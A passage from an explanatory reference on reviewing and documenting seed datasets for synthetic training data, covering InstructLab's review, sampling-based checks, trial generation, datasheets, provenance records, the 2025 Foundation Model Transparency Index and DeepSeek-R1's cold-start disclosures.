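Red Hat's sample knowledge file has a similar error. One question asks how many light years away the galaxy NGC 625 is. The passage gives a distance of 12.7 million light years and a diameter of 24,000, but the answer gives only the diameter. The guide also tells contributors not to copy answers from the passage, yet one sample answer repeats two sentences of it word for word. Red Hat's command for validating files checks their format and would not detect either problem. A person who compared the answers with the passage would find both within minutes.

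### The end of the public taxonomy

InstructLab archived the taxonomy on 9 September 2025, leaving it readable but closed to new submissions. A week earlier, InstructLab had announced that it would split the project into parts that would be easier to maintain and use, mainly as a toolkit for tuning models. The code for generating data moved to SDG Hub and the code for training moved to Training Hub, both Red Hat projects. InstructLab did not name a new location for the taxonomy or its review process in the announcement.

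Red Hat's issue tracker entry *ilab-training sdk-ification* describes part of the same change. In the first version of the commercial product, customers used the training code only through InstructLab's command-line tool. From version 2, Red Hat wanted engineers to be able to build on that code directly. The emphasis seems to have moved from gathering seeds from the public to helping organisations tune models on their own data. If so, each organisation has to decide how to review its seeds.

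Nothing in the announcement suggests that the review failed, but the announcement also gives no figures on how many submissions passed or how much they improved the model. InstructLab is therefore a good source of ideas for designing a review, though it isn't evidence that such a review is worth the effort.

### Ordinary practice

Most people check generated data far more casually. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. The interviews, held between May and August 2024, covered generated data in general, but one common method was to have a model write variations on hand-picked seeds.

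The most common form of validation was manual inspection, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One looked at some examples every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed its prompt. Another scrolled through each dataset and checked whether it made sense. Participants admitted that standards varied from person to person. One said that colleagues did not want to validate data at all under their current deadlines, and hoped to deal with quality later if time allowed.

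Two participants went further by running small studies with experts, such as doctors, and training models on small generated datasets to measure the effect. Another team kept data that the generator itself rated above 90% for confidence, though the team recognised that this was circular.

In one of the participants' stories, a team that tested products for safety wanted a model to produce responses reflecting a range of social stereotypes, but every response was about tacos. By reading the output, the team found that a fault in the pipeline was inserting one example, which mentioned Mexican food, into the prompts, where it overrode other instructions. The example was probably harmless in itself, so a reviewer who read only the seeds could easily have approved it.

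Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices*, found similar habits at Google. They interviewed ten people who worked with text datasets or built tools for working with them, mostly for large models. All ten looked through data in spreadsheets and said that judging its quality was a challenge. One explained, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle."

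In a later study with 12 participants, Qian and colleagues found that teams had begun to grade datasets as "golden" if human experts had labelled them and "silver" if a model had. To test whether a model labels as well as people do, a team needs labels more reliable than ordinary human ones, so some teams had product managers, policy staff and engineers work together on "super-golden" datasets. These often took weeks to make, and one participant said that labelling even 500 examples took a long time.

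A good seed set should arguably get the super-golden treatment, since it is about the right size and many later examples depend on it. However, none of the Google participants described using that treatment on seed sets.

### Programs and models as reviewers

These interviews are from 2023 and 2024, and models have become much better at checking text since then. Recent projects also screen more of their data automatically. *PhysDox* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unworkable plans for measuring signals from the body, started with 13,688 candidate plans. Filters removed those with missing sections, leftover prompt text or incomplete labels, which left 2,753. Removing duplicates left 993 "clean seeds". The developers then made 9,621 attempts to generate more with a model and selected a final set of 5,000.

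Programs thus removed 93% of the candidates, which would have been tedious to do by hand. But a plan can be complete and unique and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues report that pretraining data is still selected mostly with scripts of this kind, and rarely with models.

A model can check an example's meaning as well as its format. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) describes a system for data from the software company Atlassian in which GPT-4o labels the examples, a model judges the labels, and human experts review a subset with low confidence scores. This saves a lot of time, but the experts may never see mistakes in labels that the judge scores with high confidence. The risk is greater if the same model writes and judges the data. One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees expected GPT-4 to give its own answers higher scores.

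Reviewing seeds with a model now costs little. At Lambert's price of less than a cent per judgement, a model could review 3,000 seeds for under $30, though long reasoning traces would cost more. A current model would almost certainly detect the miscounted fruit. It makes sense to have a model check every seed set, preferably one from a different family than the generator, and to treat the result as a first review.

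Reading the data also helps people catch a model's mistakes. A participant in the study by Qian and colleagues once saw strange words in a model's summary of some data and immediately knew the summary was wrong, because they had already read so much of the data. Teams that use a model without first reading the data might not notice such errors.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose that a cold-start set contains 3,000 examples and 15 of them are bad. If a reviewer reads n examples chosen at random, the chance of missing all 15 is

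P(miss) = C(2985, n) / C(3000, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is close to (1 − n/3000)¹⁵. The table assumes that each example takes five minutes and that the reviewer recognises every bad one.

| Examples read | Chance of missing all 15 | Bad examples found on average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 300 | 21% | 1.5 | 25 |
| 542 | 5% | 2.7 | 45 |
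| 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 15 | 250 |

A reviewer who spends a whole day on 100 examples will therefore probably find nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample is still compatible with nearly 90 bad examples in the full set. A larger sample can show that a problem exists, but it leaves most of the bad examples in place. If the reviewer read 542 examples, about 12 of the 15 bad ones would remain.

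If the file has any order, reading a random sample is better than reading the same number of examples from the start and middle. Contributors often submit their work in batches, so the first ten examples may all come from one careful person.

Reviewers can find bad examples faster if they know who wrote each one. Suppose 20 annotators wrote 150 examples each, and all 15 bad ones came from the same person. A reviewer who reads 30 examples from every annotator has a 97% chance of finding at least one bad one, and can then find the rest by reading that annotator's other 120 examples. Reading these 720 examples takes 60 hours, compared with 250 hours for the full set of 3,000. This works only if the files record their authors, as InstructLab's did.

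### Reading everything

Most seed sets are small enough that reviewing only a sample saves too little to be worthwhile. At five minutes per example, reviewing the 15 seeds used by Honovich and colleagues would take an hour and a quarter, and reviewing the 175 in *Self-Instruct* would take less than 15 hours. Even 3,000 examples would occupy one person for about six weeks, which is affordable for a company that is about to spend far more on training. The 804,745 examples in DeepSeek's later fine-tuning set would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, so people could review only a sample of them.

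Five minutes per example is a guess, and the actual time depends on the material. A survey specialist at Google told Qian and colleagues that sorting 75 written survey answers into categories took 45 minutes, or 36 seconds each. At that speed, 3,000 examples would take 30 hours. A long proof or a medical case could take an expert half an hour.

Using experts' time can be worthwhile when the examples are well chosen. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes training models to recognise unwanted advertisements, such as clickbait. A model labels the ads first, and experts then label those for which their judgement would be most valuable. In experiments, this reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 and improved the models' agreement with the experts by up to 65%. The models sorted ads rather than generating new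 data, so the result supports careful work on small seed sets only by analogy.

Full reading has two main weaknesses. Reviewers get tired and are likely to read the two-thousandth example less carefully than the tenth. They also may not notice which kinds of example are missing, such as journeys past midnight in the teacher's set.

### A second reader

If one reader catches 80% of the bad examples, 3 of the 15 will slip through on average. A second, equally good reader who works independently would reduce that average to 0.6. Adding this reader doubles the review work, unless they read only part of the set.

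Two independent readings also give a rough idea of how many faults remain. If the first reader finds 12 bad examples, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, then

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the two reviewers have found 14 faults, so there is probably about one more. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everyone to see. For example, two labmates with the same background may both overlook a question that makes sense only in the United States.

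InstructLab's approvers received submissions with the triager's verdict attached, so they did not review them independently. This helps settle doubtful cases but is worse for finding mistakes the triager missed. A developer could get both benefits by having two people review each submission separately and a third decide where they disagree.

Reviewers may often disagree. A survey specialist at Google reported that people agreed on only 60% to 70% of labels in one exercise. Disagreement over seed examples can be useful because it often means that nobody has decided what a good answer looks like, a problem InstructLab had with jokes.

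### Trial generation

To see what the generator does with the seeds, the developer runs a trial of several hundred examples with the real prompts and settings, then tallies their lengths, layouts, opening words, empty fields, topics, names and places. It is best to write down the expected figures beforehand, because almost any output can look reasonable afterwards.

The number of examples needed depends on the rarest feature the developer cares about. If 1% of the generated questions should involve a journey past midnight, a run of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none even if nothing is wrong, so their absence is only weak evidence of a problem. In a run of 500, the chance is below 1%.

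Reviewers need far fewer examples to detect a large fault than a small one. The generator used by Honovich and colleagues left the constraints field empty in 69% of the examples it produced from their weakest seed set, and in no more than 44% from any other set. In a sample of 200 generated examples per set, the weakest set would normally have had about 125 to 151 empty fields, and the next highest about 88. Counting them would have taken minutes and pointed to the fault before any training.

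Trial generation would also have revealed the problem with the tacos. If one seed seems to dominate the output, the developer can remove it and run the trial again.

A count of unique examples can miss a lack of diversity, since a thousand different questions about trains would all count as unique. One of the people whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed judged diversity this way, by how many unique examples the generator produced in a thousand calls. Another had a model write synonyms for words in prompts that had provoked bad behaviour, and found that "red" led to other colours but also to something like "bloody". The participant suspected that political or racist meanings might have got into the data too, but did not know.

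The machine time for a trial of a few hundred examples usually costs very little, and a person can read 50 of them in an afternoon. The trial will not show whether the answers are true, and it can easily miss a fault that affects one example in a thousand.

### A small ablation before the main run

The most direct test is to train a model on the seeds, or on data generated from them, and compare the result with an alternative. Yang and colleagues call this kind of feedback "expensive and slow" when it requires pretraining a model, but fine-tuning can be quick. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about six minutes. Comparing five seed sets with three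 runs each, as Honovich and colleagues did, would take about an hour and a half, plus the time for generation and testing.

Such a test can identify a set that is clearly worse than the others. It is much less useful for choosing between two good sets, because the difference may be smaller than the variation between runs. It also measures only what the developer's benchmarks cover, and a small model may not develop a problem that appears in a larger one.

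For cold-start data, the test should include a short period of reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that the set with the best scores straight after fine-tuning can turn out worse after reinforcement learning.

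## What a record of a seed dataset should contain

A record of a seed dataset should say who wrote each seed, because reviewers can't otherwise trace bad seeds to one annotator. If a developer tests several seed sets and keeps only the best, the record should also cover the rejected sets so that colleagues know what failed. A datasheet can describe where the seeds came from, and provenance records can show what a generator made from them.

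### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2021) argued that datasets should come with a document modelled on the datasheet for an electronic component, which lists the component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Two capacitors may look interchangeable but behave differently in a particular circuit, and according to the paper, datasets can cause similar trouble in machine-learning systems.

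Their form has more than fifty questions in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
- **Composition:** what each example contains, how many there are, and whether any are wrong, offensive or sensitive.
- **Collection process:** how and when people gathered the data, who they were and what they earned.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what changed after collection, and whether the raw version survives.
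- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset and what they should not do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can obtain it and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, how they announce corrections and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because the questions may change their plans. They tried the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections.

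Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a related form, the data statement, in 2018. It is for language data and covers matters such as the native language and social background of the people who labelled the data. Data cards began at Google as a lighter kind of datasheet, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later version as documentation for teams. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, has its own form, the dataset card. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet. For seeds, the data statement is probably the most useful addition, since a small group of writers can pass on their habits to a very large dataset.

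### A datasheet for 175 seeds

The table fills in the main questions for the seeds of *Self-Instruct*, using the paper, its appendix and the notes in its code repository.

| Question | Answer | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | To start generation, encourage varied tasks and show correct ways of doing them | Yes |
| Who made it? | The researchers and their labmates, without saying which labmates | Partly |
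| Who paid? | For the whole project, US military research programmes, the research institute AI2 and an Allen Investigator award | Yes |
| What does it contain? | 175 tasks with worked examples, 25 of them classification tasks | Yes |
| Is it a selection from a larger set? | No information | No |
| Does it contain errors? | The researchers report a check of generated examples only | No |
| Is any of it offensive? | No warning, although one seed includes a racist sentence as an example of hate speech | No |
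| How did people produce it? | They wrote new tasks without consulting existing datasets | Yes |
| When? | At the start of the project, with no date | Partly |
| Who did the work, and for what pay? | The writers above, with no details of pay | Partly |
| What did it cost? | No figure for the seeds | No |
| What changed after writing? | The researchers sorted the tasks into two types, but do not mention edits or deletions | Partly |
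| Do the first drafts survive? | No information | No |
| What have people used it for? | Generating the *Self-Instruct* data | Yes |
| What should nobody use it for? | No information | No |
| How can others get it? | From GitHub, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Yes |
| Who maintains it? | The repository has an owner, but no plan for corrections | Partly |
| What happens to old versions? | No information | No |

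The researchers answer six of these 18 questions, partly answer five and leave seven open. They are clearest about the seeds' purpose and contents. Generation cost about $600 and fine-tuning $338, but nobody reports how many hours the seeds took to write, which a team planning its own set would want to know.

Filling in the form also turns up discrepancies. The paper counts one worked example per task, but its prompts print two for some seeds, such as one about sorting a list. A footnote in the appendix should give the address of the seed file but gives that of the 252 test tasks instead. Anyone who used those tasks as seeds by mistake would invalidate the test.

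According to the notes in the *Self-Instruct* repository, the released fine-tuning file contains the 175 seeds as well as the generated data, so a model trained on that file also learns directly from the seeds. The notes include a warning that the code and data may change and that users should be careful about versions. The last change listed is from March 2023.

A copy of a dataset can have less documentation than the original. The card for a copy of the seeds on Hugging Face has two sentences and a few tags, such as language and licence. The visible records list each seed's identifier, name and type, but not its writer, date or reviewer.

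### What the form leaves out

Datasheets suit datasets that people use directly, whereas seeds matter mostly through the data a generator produces from them. Gebru and colleagues also did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions.

The same 175 seeds, for example, led to a second well-known dataset. Stanford researchers used them to generate 52,000 examples for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Hack Liberty. They generated the examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, while *Self-Instruct* used the original GPT-3. A copy of the Alpaca code on Hugging Face sets three examples per prompt and a temperature of 1.0. *Self-Instruct* used eight instructions per prompt and a temperature of 0.7 to generate new tasks. A datasheet for the seeds could be identical in both cases despite these differences.

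These differences affect which mistakes matter. The published *Self-Instruct* prompts include answers for only 13 seeds, so a wrong answer in any other seed could not affect the generator's output. Alpaca's code loads all 175 seeds with their answers, so a mistake in any of them could affect the output.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) warns that synthetic datasets can pass on bias and proprietary content from the training data of the model that generated them. A seed datasheet has no obvious place to name that model.

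Nor does the form ask how many generated examples descend from each seed. In *Self-Instruct*, each new instruction came from a prompt with at least six human-written ones, so the average seed is a parent of about

52,445 × 6 / 175 ≈ 1,800 instructions.

This count of parents does not measure influence, because a seed can appear in a prompt and have no visible effect on what the generator writes.

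A thorough answer about preprocessing could mention rejected drafts, but the form has no question about why the writers rejected them. It also has no question about whether the developers tried other seed sets. This matters because the best of several sets can look good by luck. If five sets are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.2 points above the average, which is as large as many reported differences between competent seed sets. Honovich and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all five of their sets, including the weak one.

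### Provenance records

A provenance record fills many of these gaps. For one answer to the question about the late bus in the journey example, it might look like this:

```yaml
item: question_0417_answer_3
content_hash: 7c1e94
generated_from: [seed_03, seed_11, seed_16]
seed_version: 3
generator: example-model-2026-10-02
prompt: journey_prompt_v4
temperature: 0.7
arrival_time_check: passed
status: kept
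```

The hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone edits that text. If the teacher later finds a mistake in seed 11, the developer can list every question that came from a prompt containing it. With three of the twenty seeds in each prompt, that is about 1,500 of the 10,000. Without the records, the developer would have to search all 10,000 questions.

Current tools can save much of this automatically. In NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer, a developer describes each column of a planned dataset, including the seeds, the prompts and the checks. The tool generates a small preview and later the full dataset from the same description. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) says that seed identifiers, prompt inputs and dropped examples are often as useful during development as the final data. It also recommends recording the model's settings, its version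 where possible, the thresholds for each check and the instructions given to any model used as a judge.

Someone with this information may still be unable to reproduce the dataset exactly, because the company that hosts a model may change it. The information is meant as an "auditable recipe", which at least helps to show why two runs differ. When a user publishes a dataset on Hugging Face through the tool, the tool also uploads the description so others can inspect it and run it again.

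In two NVIDIA projects, much of the generated data never reached the final dataset. In one, the tool generated 300,000 database queries and kept 96,500. The other turned 50,000 seeds, each a chain of linked facts, into 24,000 questions for a search agent, and about 7,000 of the agent's attempts passed the checks. If each of those attempts came from a different seed, about 43,000 seeds contributed nothing to the final data. A datasheet for all 50,000 would mostly describe seeds that the trained model never learned from, and only records of the dropped examples could show whether the ones kept were unusually easy.

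Greco and colleagues print a sample database record with fields for the query's dialect, difficulty and validity. It has no seed identifier or generator name. The record is only an illustration, and the tool may store those details elsewhere, but a user who received the record alone could not trace it to its seed or generator.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) found similar gaps in its audit of a private collection of synthetic Japanese speech recordings about handing over a person's care. The collection began with 32 hand-written scenarios, which models turned into notes, lists of facts and spoken text. Speech software then produced the recordings.

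The links between files were good. All 113 recordings under review had an identifier, a transcript, a note and a list of facts, although one note had an empty field. The history of each recording was less complete:

- The generators' names had no dates, so one name could refer to different versions of a model.
- The recordings did not identify the speech software or the version of the code that produced them.
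- One prompt used for checking had no version number.
- A merged file hid the seeds behind some items.
- A later batch had no record of its speech-recognition check.

Chang and Zhu explain why it isn't always possible to repair such gaps afterwards. Suppose two datasets contain the same recording, labelled "scenario A". In one, a model generated the recording from scenario A. In the other, the model used scenario B, and someone later attached the wrong label. If the files store only the recording and the label, they are identical, so no analysis of the trained model can show which scenario produced the recording. A developer might then blame scenario A for a fault that came from scenario B.

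Seed identifiers also make tests fairer. In the first version of the speech data, the developers assigned 20 scenarios to training, 6 to development and 6 to the final test, so no test recording shared a scenario with a training recording. If they had divided the recordings at random, variants of one scenario could have ended up in both the training and test sets, and the model might have scored well by recognising them.

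For synthetic data in general, Chang and Zhu propose recording the source seed and how it was selected, the versions of everything used in generation, the results of filtering, and the training run that used each item. They also want records to distinguish relations such as "generated from" and "reviewed as". Proving that a seed caused a behaviour would take evidence beyond these records, such as a seed ablation.

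### Ancestry across datasets

Developers often borrow seeds from datasets that are derived from others. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, had language models read papers, project pages and blog posts to work out the ancestry of 83 popular datasets used after pretraining. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Because the system required written evidence for each link, it would have missed any source that nobody mentioned.

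One of the 83, open-instruct-v1, includes the *Self-Instruct* data more than once through different routes, and 46% of its entries are redundant. Another, Caco-1.3M, contains 38% of the problems in the mathematics test Omni-MATH. Its developers inherited these problems from earlier datasets. A developer who took seeds from Caco-1.3M could inherit them too and then report an inflated score on Omni-MATH.

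Mathematics datasets have especially long lineages. In the study, 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 14 draw directly on GSM8K. Seeds taken from either may therefore add less variety than they appear to, particularly if the generator has already trained on datasets derived from them.

### Objections to keeping records

Documentation takes time, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. One person interviewed by Kapania and colleagues described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better, which did not suit the team's pace. But seed sets are small, and writers can answer most of the questions in a few hours while the work is fresh in their minds. Software can write the provenance records. At 500 bytes each, records for all 52,445 *Self-Instruct* instructions would take about 26 megabytes.

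Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions is supposed to make creators think. That is a good reason to have a person explain why a draft was rejected, but software can copy a model's version number into thousands of records.

Companies also worry about secrecy. A datasheet can reveal proprietary information or create legal risks, and a good seed set may be easy for a competitor to copy because it is small. One practitioner in Kapania and colleagues' study thought that a competitor who knew exactly how the data was generated still could not reproduce it, but this is one person's opinion and may be less true of simple methods. A company that decides not to publish a record for these reasons can still keep one internally.

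Code and prompts are not enough to document a seed dataset, though some practitioners think they are. *Self-Instruct* released its seeds, prompts and scripts, which specify the generation process more precisely than a description could. But these files do not show who wrote which seed, which drafts the writers discarded, or whether anyone noticed the wrong answer in the task about country names.

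Code that calls another company's model is also an incomplete record. *Self-Instruct* could not establish which of GPT-3's parameters OpenAI's fine-tuning service changed. Even complete code usually preserves only the prompt that worked, not the earlier versions or the reasons for changing them. Kapania and colleagues ask how developers should record such revisions, and in 2025 they found almost no guidance on documenting synthetic data. Chang and Zhu's proposal is a start, though they have applied it to only one collection.

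The most serious objection is that people often leave the forms incomplete. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against a list based mainly on datasheets. Very few pages had more than half of the information. The pages gave the number of examples for 90% of the datasets, but details of who collected the data and what they earned for only 8%. Just 2% described other ways the creators could have processed the data, and none explained what would happen to old versions. Some of the missing details may be in papers, which the researchers did not check, and the study dates from 2023.

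Two studies found that dataset cards on Hugging Face are often incomplete. In a sample of 321 cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found at least some content in 68% of the sections describing the dataset, but in only 17% of those on how people created it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), which covers 7,433 cards, found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had something in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. A seed set that stays inside one team has few outside readers, so its documentation may well resemble that of the datasets with no downloads.

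A well-designed form can make records more complete. Rondina and colleagues found licence details for every dataset in two repositories, OpenML and UCI, but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face. They think such differences depend largely on whether a site's form includes the field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that registries admit only training datasets that have a datasheet. A generation script could apply a similar rule and not run on seeds without a named writer or version. But a strict rule may only encourage people to type "n/a", so the required part should be short.

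### A model record

The one-page record below is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard. The example entries describe the teacher's twenty journey questions. Software can fill in the rows on the generator, prompt, sampling, descendants and filters, but a person has to write most of the others.

| Field | Example entry | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, 20 examples, with a hash of the file | The *Self-Instruct* repository warns that its data may change |
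| Role | Examples in a prompt; no fine-tuning on the seeds | The released *Self-Instruct* fine-tuning file also contains the seeds |
| Writer and reviewer of each seed | One teacher wrote all 20; a colleague checked them | Reviewers can find one annotator's bad examples faster if they know who wrote what |
| Instructions to writers | "Show each step on its own line" | Outsiders cannot tell whether some of DeepSeek-R1's phrases came from a rule or from its annotators' habits |
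| Sources | All new; compared with the test questions | Caco-1.3M inherited test problems from earlier datasets |
| Layout and gaps | All show working; none runs past midnight | Honovich and colleagues' generator copied the share of empty fields in its examples |
| Known errors | Seed 7 had the wrong arrival time until version 2 | A *Self-Instruct* seed with a wrong answer was in a prompt used about 40,000 times |
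| Rejected drafts | Five: two duplicates and three without working | *HaPRL* removed 700 traces with faults that had caused endless loops |
| Other sets tried | Two, with the scores of both | One of Honovich and colleagues' five sets scored about five points below the rest |
| Generator | Name, dated version and base model; the student has a different base | Preferences hidden in numbers spread mainly between models with the same base |
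| Prompt and settings | Prompt version 4, temperature 0.7 | Different wording around the same seeds changed scores by up to 1.8 points |
| Sampling | Three seeds at random in each prompt | A seed could appear in a fifth of all prompts in one project and in one of 10,000 in another |
| Descendants | About 1,500 questions per seed, listed by identifier | NVIDIA's 50,000 search seeds led to only about 7,000 usable attempts |
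| Filters | Correct arrival time; share of answers kept | Two filters that each kept half of the output preserved 57% and 5% of rare words |
| Later rounds | None planned | Traits from seeds grew most reliably when preference training continued from the same weights |
| Upkeep | A contact and a dated list of corrections | Rondina and colleagues found no list of errors for any of 100 datasets |

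## What developers disclose and what the law asks

Transparency scores and training-data laws now cover synthetic data, but mostly just whether a developer used it, which model generated it, and what it was for. A developer can disclose all of this without mentioning a seed. The most detailed public accounts of seed data have come from research papers. DeepSeek's account was far more detailed in the peer-reviewed version of its paper than in the preprint.

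### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023 a team from several American universities has scored AI companies on how much they publish about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

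Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company had a chance to respond.

Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data. Five more cover the data's properties, such as its size and whether outsiders could replicate it. On average, companies earned 31% of the points in the first group and 15% in the second, the lowest share for any major subject. The table converts each company's percentages into points.

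| Company | Total (of 100) | Acquiring data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
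| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce the reported average.)

Five of the twelve indicators on acquiring data concern seed data: the sources of newly commissioned human data, the instructions given to the people who wrote it, their pay and conditions, the sources of synthetic data, and its purpose. IBM earned all five points, and so did AI21 Labs. AI21 Labs missed only one of the twelve points, which must be the one for naming its sources of licensed data, because only IBM earned that point. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the five, OpenAI at most one, and Amazon and Alibaba at most two each. Wan and colleagues also report that Meta disclosed less about its instructions for creating data in 2025 than in 2024.

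A company can earn a point without revealing much. For example, it can earn the point for pay and conditions by stating that it does not know what they are. In the 2024 edition, several companies gained points on human labour by stating that they used none.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this is a poor measure of the trend. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different group of companies. Better evidence comes from the nine companies scored in both years, seven of which got lower scores, and from facts that companies stopped publishing. AI21 Labs, for example, had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted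 agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write their own, so their low scores partly reflect how little the researchers could find in public, though a member of the public would have had the same difficulty.

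The results came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). They are a year old and cover models since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Why a perfect score can leave out the seeds

The indicators on human and synthetic data cover only a company's five largest sources by volume. The researchers narrowed their questions to what mattered most because earlier editions had shown that companies disclosed nothing on some subjects. This is reasonable for a training set of trillions of tokens, but it tends to exclude seeds, whose importance has little to do with their volume.

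The index also defines a source of synthetic data as the mechanism that generated it. A sample answer that would earn the point names two models, an earlier one and a draft version of the current one, without describing what was in their prompts. The developer in the journey example could earn both points for synthetic data by naming the generator and explaining that it wrote practice questions. The teacher would count as a source of human data only because the developer had no larger sources. A company that also buys millions of preference judgements would not list a teacher who supplied twenty questions.

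The indicator on replicating the data comes closest to requiring developers to disclose seeds, since nobody could repeat a generation run without them. IBM earned that point, and Writer is the only other company that may have, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned just one point on data properties, for disclosing the size of the data.

### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek disclosed much more about its small cold-start dataset in September 2025 than it had in January. The January preprint's short passage on the data, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, lists several approaches that DeepSeek "explored": giving a model a long worked example to follow, asking directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, collecting readable answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and having annotators refine the results. It does not report how many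 examples came from each approach. The supplement to the peer-reviewed paper, published in September, gives a step-by-step account.

| Detail | Preprint, January 2025 | Supplement, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of examples | Thousands of examples |
| Origin of the reasoning | Several approaches, with no proportions | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at a stated temperature |
| Automatic filters | Readability | Correct answers, readability, repetition and mixed languages |
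| Other models used | Not named | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V2.5, with their tasks |
| Prompts for those models | None | Several |
| Work done by people | Refining the results | Rewriting sample traces and checking the model's rewrites |
| Annotators' number, identity and instructions | None | None |

Without the additional details, a reader of the preprint's passage would know that DeepSeek wanted readable answers, but not that people had deliberately made the reasoning sound conversational.

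Peer review may have prompted DeepSeek to disclose these details. The timing fits, but it isn't proof, because DeepSeek also had eight months to write a longer account, and a supplement has room for material that a preprint might leave out.

Even with the longer account, the index's scorers gave DeepSeek only two of the twelve points for acquiring data, both for synthetic data. They based both points on the preprint's cold-start passage and noted that the journal version clarified which models were involved. They withheld the point for listing all methods of acquiring data because DeepSeek had not fully explained what data it used to develop R1 from DeepSeek-V3.

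DeepSeek scores zero on all three indicators on human data, each with the comment "No information provided." The comment is slightly unfair, since the passage quoted a few lines further down mentions human annotators. But DeepSeek named no team or contractor and published no instructions, so the scores seem right.

In the supplement, DeepSeek also states that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase came from the web. But it acknowledges that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the denial is more about its intentions than about what the data contained. Outsiders cannot check either without the data.

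Information can also be public and still hard to find. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent built on Claude 4 as a second searcher for information about the six companies that had not written reports. For DeepSeek, it missed four pieces of information about data and other inputs that people had found, and found one they had missed. Across all six companies, the agent was better than people at finding information about how companies distribute and monitor their models, but worse at finding information about inputs. The researchers think this is because information about inputs is often deep inside a few long documents. Today's agents would probably miss less, but a short summary of the seed data would still help people who don't know to look in a supplement.

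### Open weights, open data and voluntary reports

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models that the index assessed, yet all three scored below average. People can use weights to run and modify a model, but they can't read its seed examples from them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. It also mentions a more open project, in which a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code.

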